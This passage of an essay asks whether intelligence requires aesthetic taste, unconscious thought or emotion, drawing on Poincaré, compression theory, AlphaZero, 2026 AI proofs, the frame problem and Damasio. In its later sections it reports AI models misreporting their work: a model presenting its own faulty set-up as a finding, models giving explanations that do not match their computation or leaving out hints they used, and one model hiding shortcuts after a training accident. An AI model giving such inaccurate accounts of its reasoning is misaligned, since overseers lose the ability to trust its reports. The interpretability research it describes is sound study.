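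The Marginalian (2013) presents the more romantic idea that the unconscious self "knows how to choose, to divine" as Poincaré's conclusion. In the chapter, Poincaré raises this only as a possibility and says he would hate to accept it. He can avoid it because the unconscious can combine ideas blindly if aesthetic feeling acts as a sieve for the results. A formal optimiser could also follow this procedure of generating candidates, filtering them and verifying the survivors.

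Poincaré also admitted that the sieve sometimes let through sudden ideas that turned out to be false. He noticed that such ideas would nearly always have satisfied his sense of elegance if they had been true. The sieve is therefore a heuristic that selects for elegance rather than truth.

Hadamard's *The psychology of invention in the mathematical field* (1945) developed this account. It divided invention into stages, listed in MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind* as preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. (Whether incubation, or setting a problem aside, helps is part of the question of unconscious thought.) Hadamard agreed that a sense of beauty selects among combinations, but he thought it also guides the earlier choice of what to work on. Nobody can know beforehand whether a question will lead anywhere, so he thought the only guide was a feeling that it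 deserves attention. For example, Vito Volterra extended calculus from numbers to whole functions because this seemed a harmonious way to complete the subject, and physicists later found uses for it.

One success doesn't show how often the feeling is right, and Hadamard did not count the elegant research programmes that came to nothing. His sources were mostly eminent mathematicians remembering their best moments. Poincaré believed that few people had this sensibility. The educational researcher Seymour Papert questioned this in a 1978 essay, reproduced by the Daily Papert as *The Mathematical Unconscious*. He pointed out that if Poincaré's model were true of ordinary mathematical thinking, schools would be badly wrong to treat beauty as an optional extra.

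### Interest as progress in compression

A whole that the mind can take in without effort is much like a thing with a short description. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, made this idea formal. In his theory, data are more beautiful to an observer the more briefly that observer can describe them. Interest is something else, the rate at which the description is getting shorter. For a single step of learning:

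interest = C(before) − C(after)

C is the number of bits the observer needs to describe the data. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, C depends on what the observer has found so far.

Suppose an observer sees no pattern in 100 binary digits and stores them as they are, in 100 bits. Then it notices that the second half repeats the first. It now needs only the first 50 digits and, say, 10 bits to record the repetition, so its description falls to 60 bits.

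| Data | Bits before | Bits after | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digits with a repeated half, pattern just found | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The same digits, seen again | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 coin tosses | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 zeros, pattern already known | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The coin tosses score zero because they contain no pattern, so no amount of study shortens their description. The zeros score zero because the observer has nothing left to learn about them. They have the shortest description in the table, which makes them the most "beautiful" data, yet they are dull. Schmidhuber's measure also differs from surprise in the usual statistical sense, since an observer seeking that kind of surprise would keep watching coin tosses, which always remain unpredictable.

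Schmidhuber restricts the theory to observers with limited computing power, which excludes AIXI. AIXI gives weight to every computable hypothesis from the start, so only new observations change its beliefs, and it can never find a shorter description of its data by thinking harder. An agent with limited computing power can find shorter descriptions this way, and it can use its rate of progress to decide where to look next. A designer could make this compression progress the objective of a formal optimiser, or add it as a bonus to another objective. Schmidhuber mentions artificial systems with this kind of curiosity going back to 1990.

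The theory has trouble distinguishing important patterns from trivial ones. *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* contrasts mathematics with speedrunning, or finishing video games as fast as possible. Speedrunners also discover many regularities, but mathematical culture selects for findings that people can reuse. A pattern that saves 40 bits once is less useful than one that saves 5 bits in each of 100 later problems, but an observer that measures progress only on its current data will prefer the first. A better selection signal would predict how useful an idea will be elsewhere, which is close to the role Hadamard gave to beauty, but it would be much harder to compute than progress on current data.

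### Selection without human taste

Game-playing programs can use a selection signal to narrow their search greatly without human taste. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means examining 35^6 lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. A program that keeps only the three most promising moves at each step examines 3^6, or 729, but it may discard the best move. If the filter keeps the best move 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the program has about a 74% chance of keeping the best line through all six. At 80% per step, the chance falls to about 26%.

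AlphaZero learned its filter by playing against itself, without studying any human games. For each position, its neural network gives every legal move a probability, which directs the search towards promising moves. It also estimates the final result, so the program does not have to play the line out to the end. Training adjusted the estimates to match how the games ended, and the probabilities to match the moves the search had preferred. In tests that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6.

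So an effective sieve can develop from wins and losses alone, with nobody's taste to guide it. People sometimes find beauty in the results afterwards. In 2016 AlphaGo, a related DeepMind program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand. Commentators suspected a mistake, and later many players called Move 37 beautiful. (AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it is a less pure example than AlphaZero.)

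Every game, however, has a clear result, and a program can play millions of them. A proof checker can show just as quickly whether a proof is correct, but there is no quick test of whether a question was worth asking. The value of Volterra's generalisation became clear only after years. We should therefore expect machines to learn which steps to try within a problem before they learn which problems to choose. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* (2026) describes a corresponding shift in the value of mathematicians' work from execution towards judgement.

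### Does beauty track truth?

If beauty were a reliable guide to good ideas, we might expect experts to agree about it. Mathematicians do agree to some extent about famous formulas. In 2014 the neuroscientist Semir Zeki and colleagues asked 15 mathematicians to rate 60 formulas. They most consistently rated Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, as beautiful and an infinite series for 1/π by Ramanujan as ugly. But Euler's identity is famous for its beauty, so its reputation may account for part of the agreement.

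Agreement is much weaker for a single proof. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to assess the same proof and found widespread disagreement about its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and usefulness. Their earlier study, *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), found that mathematicians' judgements of a proof's beauty had almost nothing to do with how simple they thought it was. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's theory but doesn't refute it, because a proof that an expert finds intricate may still have a short description in terms of what that expert already knows. Disagreement could even help a field, since people with different tastes will explore different directions, but it also means that humans may not share a single sense of beauty that a machine could be said to lack.

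The best-known case against trusting beauty is *Lost in Math* (2018), by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. She argues that physicists came to prefer theories that were simple, elegant and "natural", meaning free of unexplained very large or very small numbers. These preferences led many of them to expect that the Large Hadron Collider would find the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory that pairs each known type of particle with another. The collider has found none. In her view, a theory's beauty is no reason to believe it unless there is independent evidence that beautiful theories are more likely to be true.

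Defenders of beauty can cite Paul Dirac, who was drawn to his equation for the electron partly by its elegance. The equation led to the prediction of antimatter. One example does not establish a success rate, but it suggests that taste is useful for proposing theories as long as experiments can eliminate the bad ones. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* raises the concern that theoretical physics degenerated as it lost new input from experiment, and asks how mathematics avoids the same fate. Proof is part of the answer, but it eliminates only false statements, so a field could keep proving true and elegant theorems that lead to nothing further.

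Elegant guesses can also fail in mathematics. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected the tidier answer of 2 for technical as well as aesthetic reasons, so the case doesn't show that taste alone misled them.

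### The AI proofs of 2026

A proof produced with AI suggests that discovering a deep theorem doesn't require an idea that people would find elegant. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, and that checks found no errors. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge thought most of it was probably unnecessary. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

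Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what such a proof is worth. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to grasp a proof, share it and gain insight from it. Collas had already described theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematics, and human understanding as its real product, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Persiflage agrees that understanding is the goal but defends the release. Persiflage writes that proofs used to come with their authors' understanding but can now come without it, so mathematicians can start trying to understand a proof they already have.

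Both sides accept that the system found the proof before anyone could explain it. This is good evidence that a system can reach a very deep result by a route people find ugly. But it doesn't suggest that the system had no signal for choosing which steps to try, because nobody reaches such a proof by trying steps at random.

The proof also did not stay ugly for long. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. They also posted a 300,000-line edition intended to be more readable. People will accept four times the length for a clearer proof, which is hard to explain if elegance is nothing but compression. Prose explanations take longer to produce. By 22 November Rubinstein's own guide, written with the help of several AI systems,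 had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

Researchers also simplified OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, posting shorter arguments within days, according to Lance Fortnow. People's first proofs are often clumsy too. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have largely forgotten Niels Abel's original proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, while the framework Évariste Galois developed for such questions transformed algebra. It is fairer to compare an AI's first proof with a human's first proof than with one that mathematicians have refined for a century.

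In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes a more specific fault in AI-written proofs, which often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the most original ones. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. The lack of such signs suggests that the model can't tell which steps matter, but it might also reflect how the model learned to write, since a model could put most of its effort into the hard step and still describe it in one line.

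Some AI proofs are readable. Tao reports on the second round of First Proof, a test with ten unpublished research problems. Experts marked the solutions for exposition as well as correctness. For seven of the problems, they judged at least one AI system's solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Those systems were already available to the public in May.

### Who chose the problems?

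People chose the most famous problems. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, he set out to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right analogue of that setting for the real problem. Claude then made suggestions that astonished him, including how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result to Move 37. The comparison fits in one respect, which is that people set the task and the machine found a promising step that experts would not have expected.

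In September 2026, before that proof, Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, discussed how models could combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. The successes since then are mostly answers to existing questions, so they are weak evidence on whether he is right. Tao points out that solving problems used to be a good proxy for the other goals of mathematics, including creating works of lasting aesthetic value. A system that optimises heavily for solutions can break that connection.

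### Picking out what matters in ordinary research

The research group Epoch AI tested AI models' judgement by giving them tasks that its own staff do and grading them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October results, summarised in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

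In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives November results for six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault may be the most serious, because a system that can't recognise better work has no basis for revising its own. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points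 below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so benchmark results don't show how good a model's judgement is.

These are a few tasks from one organisation, and only the cluttered chart is plainly a failure of taste. Mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery is bad scientific reasoning, which a person with excellent taste could also be guilty of. But the results do show how a weak selection signal hurts performance, because the models could produce plausible ideas and analyses but lost marks for failing to tell which of them mattered. The gap is also closing in places. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

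### When human taste is part of the task

The ordinary meaning of "intelligent" doesn't require a love of beauty. A mathematician who proved deep theorems but was indifferent to elegance would seem odd, but not stupid. The sense of beauty may have evolved to help people choose which ideas to pursue, but AlphaZero chooses strong moves without any sign of it.

In practice, an intelligent system needs some signal for choosing which ideas to pursue. AIXI can do without one because it considers every possibility, but a real system has to abandon most of its ideas before it knows where they lead. The signal doesn't have to match human taste if the environment provides a clear test of success, as in chess or formal proof checking.

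A system needs to predict human taste when people are part of its environment. A proof checker can accept a proof of 17 million lines as readily as one of 76,000, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof will prefer the shorter one. Tao considers the most valuable stage to be the one at which mathematicians give a result its "right proof rather than its first proof". At that stage, a system would have to predict what its readers will find clear and illuminating. It could learn to do that as it learns anything else about its environment, without finding the proof beautiful itself.

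## Does intelligence require unconscious thought or emotion?

Poincaré believed that much of the work of invention happened outside his awareness. If a formal optimiser has no awareness, all of its processing is unconscious in this sense, as a pocket calculator's is. People who think that machines lack depth must therefore mean something more specific. They may mean skill that nobody can put into rules, such as knowing at a glance what matters in a situation, or the ability to solve a problem while attending to something else. Or they may mean the unconscious of psychoanalysis, a set of conflicting wishes that the mind hides from itself. Emotion raises a similar question, because it too can shape a choice before a person has reasoned about it.

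### Which facts matter?

The case for skill beyond rules rests largely on the frame problem, which AI researchers described in 1969 while trying to express the effects of actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. The program paints a red object blue and moves it to the garden. It can then conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that the object is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer could add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 of these rules.

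Logicians have more or less solved this version of the problem by letting a program assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed. Philosophers took up a wider version, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context.

Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, along with any spoon inside it, but it can ignore the temperature of the room. Checking every stored fact after every movement would take far too long, so the robot should check only the relevant ones. Which facts are relevant depends on the context: it matters that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The robot therefore has to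 recognise the context first, but to do that it has to pick out the context's relevant features, which is the same problem again. Fast retrieval doesn't solve this. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that those are the things to look up.

Even the assumption that most things stay the same depends on how one describes them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with the "fridgeon", any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. The assumption works only with a sensible choice of properties, and logic alone doesn't determine which properties to use. AIXI has a similar problem because the choice of reference machine determines which descriptions of the world are short.

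### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the regress as a sign that the whole approach was wrong. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, had proposed giving computers "frames", which described typical situations, such as birthday parties, and listed the facts normally relevant to them. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and another to determine when that one applied.

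Dreyfus thinks people escape the regress because experience changes how things look to them, so they don't have to start with neutral facts and then pick out the relevant ones. A teacher, for example, ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom and attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the windows stand out as things to open. Dreyfus takes this idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He finds a possible mechanism for it in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded the brain activity of rabbits as they learned to recognise smells. When a rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the other smells shifted as well. Freeman concluded that a brain, unlike a computer's memory, doesn't store each item in a separate compartment.

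Unforeseen facts are the hardest case. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally it matters more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Experienced gamblers can recognise that such a fact is relevant, even though no list of factors would have included it. Dreyfus once found this ability almost magical, but he came to think that an account like Freeman's could explain it.

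People find some things salient because of their needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and culture. Dreyfus argues that to act intelligently in the human world, a machine would need a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one. His claim is about what intelligence requires in practice, not what the word means.

### Is relevance beyond computation?

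Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further. The group, which includes the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, uses the term "relevance realization" for the ability to pick out what matters, and argues that no algorithm can fully capture it. An algorithm operates in a "small world", where someone has already settled what the possible inputs and moves are. An organism lives in a "large world", and has to turn a vague predicament into a definite problem before it can solve anything. They give several reasons why computation can't do this:

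- Nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be relevant, so there is no fixed set of options to search.
- Relevant things have no general property in common that a definition could pick out.
- Deciding what to search is itself a problem. If an algorithm treats it as another search, it must first decide what to include in that search, and so on without end.
- Things are relevant only to an agent with goals. Living things have goals of their own because they must keep working to stay alive, while a machine's goals come from outside.

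Jaeger and colleagues conclude that intelligence can't be a kind of computational optimisation. If they are right, a formal optimiser running on a computer would eventually fail in the real world, however fast the computer was.

The regress shows only that no agent can choose all of its frames by deliberating, so every agent must at some point rely on a sensitivity it did not choose. Jaeger and colleagues count a bacterium as realising relevance when it changes how often it tumbles to reach food and avoid toxins. The bacterium never deliberated about what to sense, because natural selection had already settled that. Training could end the regress for a machine in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that an organism's sensitivity grows out of its own struggle to survive, whereas engineers impose a machine's from outside. That difference in origin is real, but they don't show that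 it limits what the finished system can do.

Jaeger and colleagues also compare their argument with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and they think we should hardly expect the living world to be easier to formalise. But computers can still prove theorems despite incompleteness, and an animal's sense of what matters is also incomplete, as when a moth flies into a flame. Intelligence requires a system to judge relevance correctly often enough, not to capture it completely. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic this process to some extent, so the disagreement is partly about where the mimicry fails, which people can test.

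### Relevance without rules

Hubert Dreyfus was criticising programs that stored explicit facts and rules. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted this approach with a rival one that simulated the interactions of neurons and took learning as its model of intelligence. Today's language models descend from the rival approach, and nobody writes rules to tell them what is relevant.

Much of the selection happens through a mechanism called attention. As a model processes each word, it scores every earlier word for how useful it is likely to be, and then converts the scores into weights:

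weight of word i = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the words).

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word were "small", "it" would refer to the suitcase. Suppose that when a model answers what is too big, "trophy" scores 4, "suitcase" scores 1 and one other word scores 0. The trophy then gets about 94% of the weight. The model has no list of facts about luggage and no separate step for recognising the context. Training adjusted the numbers that produce the scores until they helped to predict text, and changing one word in the context can change the scores.

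Attention does check everything in the passage it is given. For 1,000 tokens, each attention unit makes about half a million comparisons, and for 100,000 tokens, about five billion. Computers can do this many because each comparison is simple arithmetic, not reasoning. But what the model learned in training is spread across billions of numbers, all of which training can alter at once, and the model doesn't go through it fact by fact. In this respect, the model resembles Freeman's rabbits more than Minsky's frames.

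GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the player has to work out what matters. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms can't frame a problem for themselves. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a grid with a fixed list of actions is still a small world. That reply is weaker for the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects from real clients. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a professional standard on many of those projects without a body, and without anyone programming in the detailed model of one that Dreyfus thought necessary.

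A defender of Dreyfus can still say that the model got its sense of relevance from people, since it learned from text that reflects what matters to creatures with bodies, who get hungry and tired. If so, models should do worse in situations that people have seldom described. They also make the kind of errors one would expect from the frame problem. In the experiment with business students, models often applied a story irrelevant to the problem, and in Epoch AI's tests GPT-6 Astra presented a fault in its own set-up as a key finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the frame problem arises for neural networks as well.

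The success of learned systems is evidence that a machine can pick out relevant facts, but it also leaves largely open the philosophers' question of how this is done. Engineers can train a network to do it without being able to explain how the network does so or predict when it will fail.

Still, the regress means that a limited system must select some facts without deliberating about them, so in practice it needs unconscious processing in this thin sense. AIXI doesn't need it only because it can consider everything. Present evidence suggests that a human body is not the only way to acquire the skill.

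### Solving a problem by leaving it alone

In Poincaré's account of discovery, an unconscious process keeps working on a problem for hours or days after the thinker has put it down. Psychologists test for this by interrupting some people partway through a problem and letting others work straight through. Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 such studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* and found that a break improved performance by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who took a break would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time.

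Breaks helped more with divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for an object, than with verbal or visual puzzles that need a single insight. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break, and less when they spent it on a demanding task.

This is decent evidence that breaks help, but not that the unconscious solves problems during them. A person may forget a bad approach and come back with a better one, or may think about the problem consciously in idle moments. Conscious thought would explain why demanding breaks help less, since they leave fewer idle moments, but unconscious work might also suffer if it competed with the demanding task for the same mental resources.

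Search programs get a similar benefit from random restarts, in which the program abandons its current attempt and begins somewhere else. If each restart has an independent 20% chance of leading to a solution, five restarts have about a 67% chance of finding one, while a program that stays on a hopeless path has no chance. A formal optimiser with limited time can use restarts without having anything like an unconscious mind.

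### The large test of unconscious thought

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that unconscious thought can handle much more information than conscious thought, and that people therefore make complex choices better if something distracts them before they decide. News reports turned this into advice to sleep on big decisions.

In a typical experiment, people read 12 facts about each of four cars. Some then think about the cars for three minutes while others do a word puzzle, and then everyone picks a car. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated this with 399 students under the conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable to it. Each student chose a car and an apartment, one after deliberating and the other after doing a puzzle. The best option had nine good features out of 12, two others had six,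 and the worst had three.

| Share of people who chose the best option | After deliberation | After distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Six earlier experiments by supporters | 31% | 62% |
| Large replication, all choices | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| Large replication, each student's first choice | 55.6% | 55.2% |

The difference of 3.7 percentage points across all choices could easily have arisen by chance. In the earlier experiments each person chose only once, so the first choices are the fairest comparison, and they showed no difference. These results were 7.83 times as probable if distraction has no effect as if it has the kind of effect supporters expected from the earlier experiments.

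Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from experiments of this type, including their own. Distraction had a small average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. But only 12 results significantly favoured distraction, while four significantly favoured deliberation. The 12 came from relatively small and imprecise studies, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result went unpublished. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the advantage to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction relies on an estimate of what the missing studies would have found, so the large experiment is the better evidence.

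Students who could stop deliberating whenever they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people had formed their opinions while they were still reading, and that neither the puzzle nor further thought changed them. The experiment removes the best-known evidence that unconscious thought is a better way to handle complexity. It doesn't show that unconscious processing is useless, because some of that early judgement may well have been unconscious. A program that only counted the good features would have chosen the best option every time.

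### Damasio's patients

The evidence that intelligence requires emotion comes from people who seem to have lost some of their capacity for emotion. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a man he called Elliot, whose frontal lobes were damaged by a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, and he could list the options in a situation and predict their consequences. But he repeatedly made disastrous decisions, lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and seemed to feel little about any of it. After listing many sensible options in one test, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour comparing two possible dates for an appointment, then accepted one at once when Damasio suggested it.

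Damasio explained such cases with what he called somatic markers. When people consider an option that has turned out badly before, they get a slight bodily reaction, such as a sinking feeling or sweating palms, which steers them away before they have worked out why. Without these reactions, a person has to reason through every option and can't easily settle on one.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised the Iowa Gambling Task to measure this. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards from four decks.

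| | Each of the two bad decks | Each of the two good decks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually try all the decks and are tempted by the bad ones before moving to the good ones. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes tended to stay with the bad decks. In a 1997 experiment, ten healthy players began to choose well before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks. By then, they had also begun to sweat slightly when they were about to reach for one. Six patients never developed this sweating response. Three of them could eventually say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Many readers took this to show that emotion can guide people to a good choice before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge alone isn't enough.

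Later experiments weakened that conclusion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well usually already knew which decks were better. Patients with a disease that greatly reduces the body's automatic reactions also did well on the task, which is a problem for a theory that relies on feedback from the body. Damasio allows that the brain can simulate these reactions without the body, which protects the theory but makes it harder to test. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to reverse their first impression. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with frontal damage did about as well as healthy people. These patients may therefore have trouble unlearning a preference rather than lack a gut feeling.

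### Can a learned value estimate replace emotion?

A very simple program can learn the card game. For each deck it keeps an estimate V of what a card is worth, and after each card it applies the rule

new V = old V + α × (result − old V),

where α sets how fast it learns. Let α be 0.1 and let every estimate start at zero. In the original game, one of the bad decks pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, which raises its estimate to about 57. The ninth card brings a loss of $1,250 along with the usual $100, and the estimate drops to about −64. Eight winning cards from a good deck give an estimate of about 28, so the program now switches to the good deck.

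If the program learns from losses at only a fifth of the normal rate, the ninth card reduces the bad deck's estimate to about 33. That is still above 28, so the program stays with the bad deck, much as the patients did. This shows that a fault in learning values can produce the same behaviour in a system without feelings, though it doesn't show what went wrong in the patients' brains.

In a note to his paper, Dreyfus himself proposes adding a form of reinforcement learning to Freeman's model, so that a rabbit approaching a carrot learns how much reward to expect and can notice on the way if that expectation falls. AlphaZero's estimate of who will win serves the same purpose in chess.

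Emotion does more than estimate value. The computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that it works as an interrupt, as when fear makes a person stop what they are doing. Engineers can build interrupts as well. Emotions also show other people what someone is likely to do, and they help determine what a person wants.

This last function explains why Elliot is a poor model of a formal optimiser. He could predict outcomes, but his predictions no longer seemed to matter enough to him to settle a choice. In terms of the three-part definition, his world model seems to have become disconnected from his objective. This can't happen to a formal optimiser, because its objective gives every outcome a number and its choice rule uses those numbers. Damasio's patients are good evidence that intelligent action requires some way of valuing outcomes, which a formal optimiser has by definition. The evidence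 doesn't show that the valuing has to be felt.

### What would inner conflict add?

The unconscious of psychoanalysis is different because it involves conflicting wishes. Possati (2020), in *Algorithmic unconscious*, applies the idea to AI without crediting machines with feelings or awareness. He stresses that Sigmund Freud's unconscious includes only what the mind keeps out of awareness, and that this material returns in disguise as dreams and slips of the tongue.

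In Possati's view, an AI system combines three forces: the human desire to recognise ourselves in a machine, the logic of its programs, and the physical hardware. These don't fit together naturally, so the system's makers have to negotiate between them at every level, from the transistors to the programming language. The finished system hides this negotiation. The programmer doesn't need to know how the circuits work, and the user needs to know even less. The hidden tensions appear as errors, which Possati thinks we should interpret as Freud interpreted slips.

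At its best, this approach helps explain why a system goes wrong when nothing in it is broken. Possati discusses an example from the writer Cathy O'Neil, in which software finds poor people and bombards them with advertisements for student loans, on the theory that education leads to better jobs. Then a recession comes, and the graduates can't find work or repay their debts, so they end up poorer. A search for faulty code would find nothing, because the error makes sense only in light of what the system's makers wanted and took for granted.

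The comparison with repression is less convincing. Programming languages hide the circuits for convenience, and anyone with the right manuals can look at them, so by Possati's own distinction the circuits are hidden but not repressed. The desires in his account and the reluctance to reopen settled questions both belong to people. Possati might accept this, since he uses "artificial intelligence" to mean the interaction between people and machines. But then the algorithmic unconscious isn't a trait that an optimiser could have or lack on its own.

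Competition inside a system can add to its abilities. Jaeger and colleagues describe how organisms set strategies against each other, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones, and shift their effort as each succeeds or fails. Disagreement can also correct errors. If three independent methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 78% of the time. Optimisers can use this kind of competition too, and AIXI's rival hypotheses are an example.

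None of this requires a system to have incompatible desires or to hide one of them from itself. An optimiser with two aims can give each a weight and look for the best compromise. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that real self-deception can be useful because people who believe their own lies are harder to catch. That would be an ability, but it helps only an agent whose face or voice might otherwise give it away. On this evidence, the psychoanalytic unconscious is a human trait that intelligence does not require.

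### When a model's explanation doesn't match its computation

Like people who misunderstand themselves, language models can misdescribe how they reach an answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, can now compare how a model reaches an answer with the explanation it gives. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

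In another test, the researchers asked the model for a calculation it couldn't do, involving the cosine of a large number, and said they had got 4 themselves. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would fit. A separate Anthropic study in 2025 put hints into questions and checked whether reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

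People also give wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned position. A model's account of its arithmetic may be wrong for a comparable reason. It learned to add by whatever method gave correct answers and learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1, and its training did not have to connect the two.

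The resemblance to an unconscious is only partial. Calling one process unconscious suggests that another is conscious, and a written explanation doesn't prove that any process is. The separation between a model's internal processing and what it can report is also incomplete. In later tests at Anthropic, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, it correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The model's method of addition isn't among the things it learned to report, but nothing suggests that the method is hidden because it is unwelcome, as a repressed wish would be.

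The closest parallel to Freud's censor is a training accident that Google described in October 2026. Training mistakenly penalised a model's written reasoning, and the model became more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them. But the penalty was part of the training process, not the model, and there is no sign that the model was hiding anything from itself.

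## Does intelligence require reasoning as humans do?

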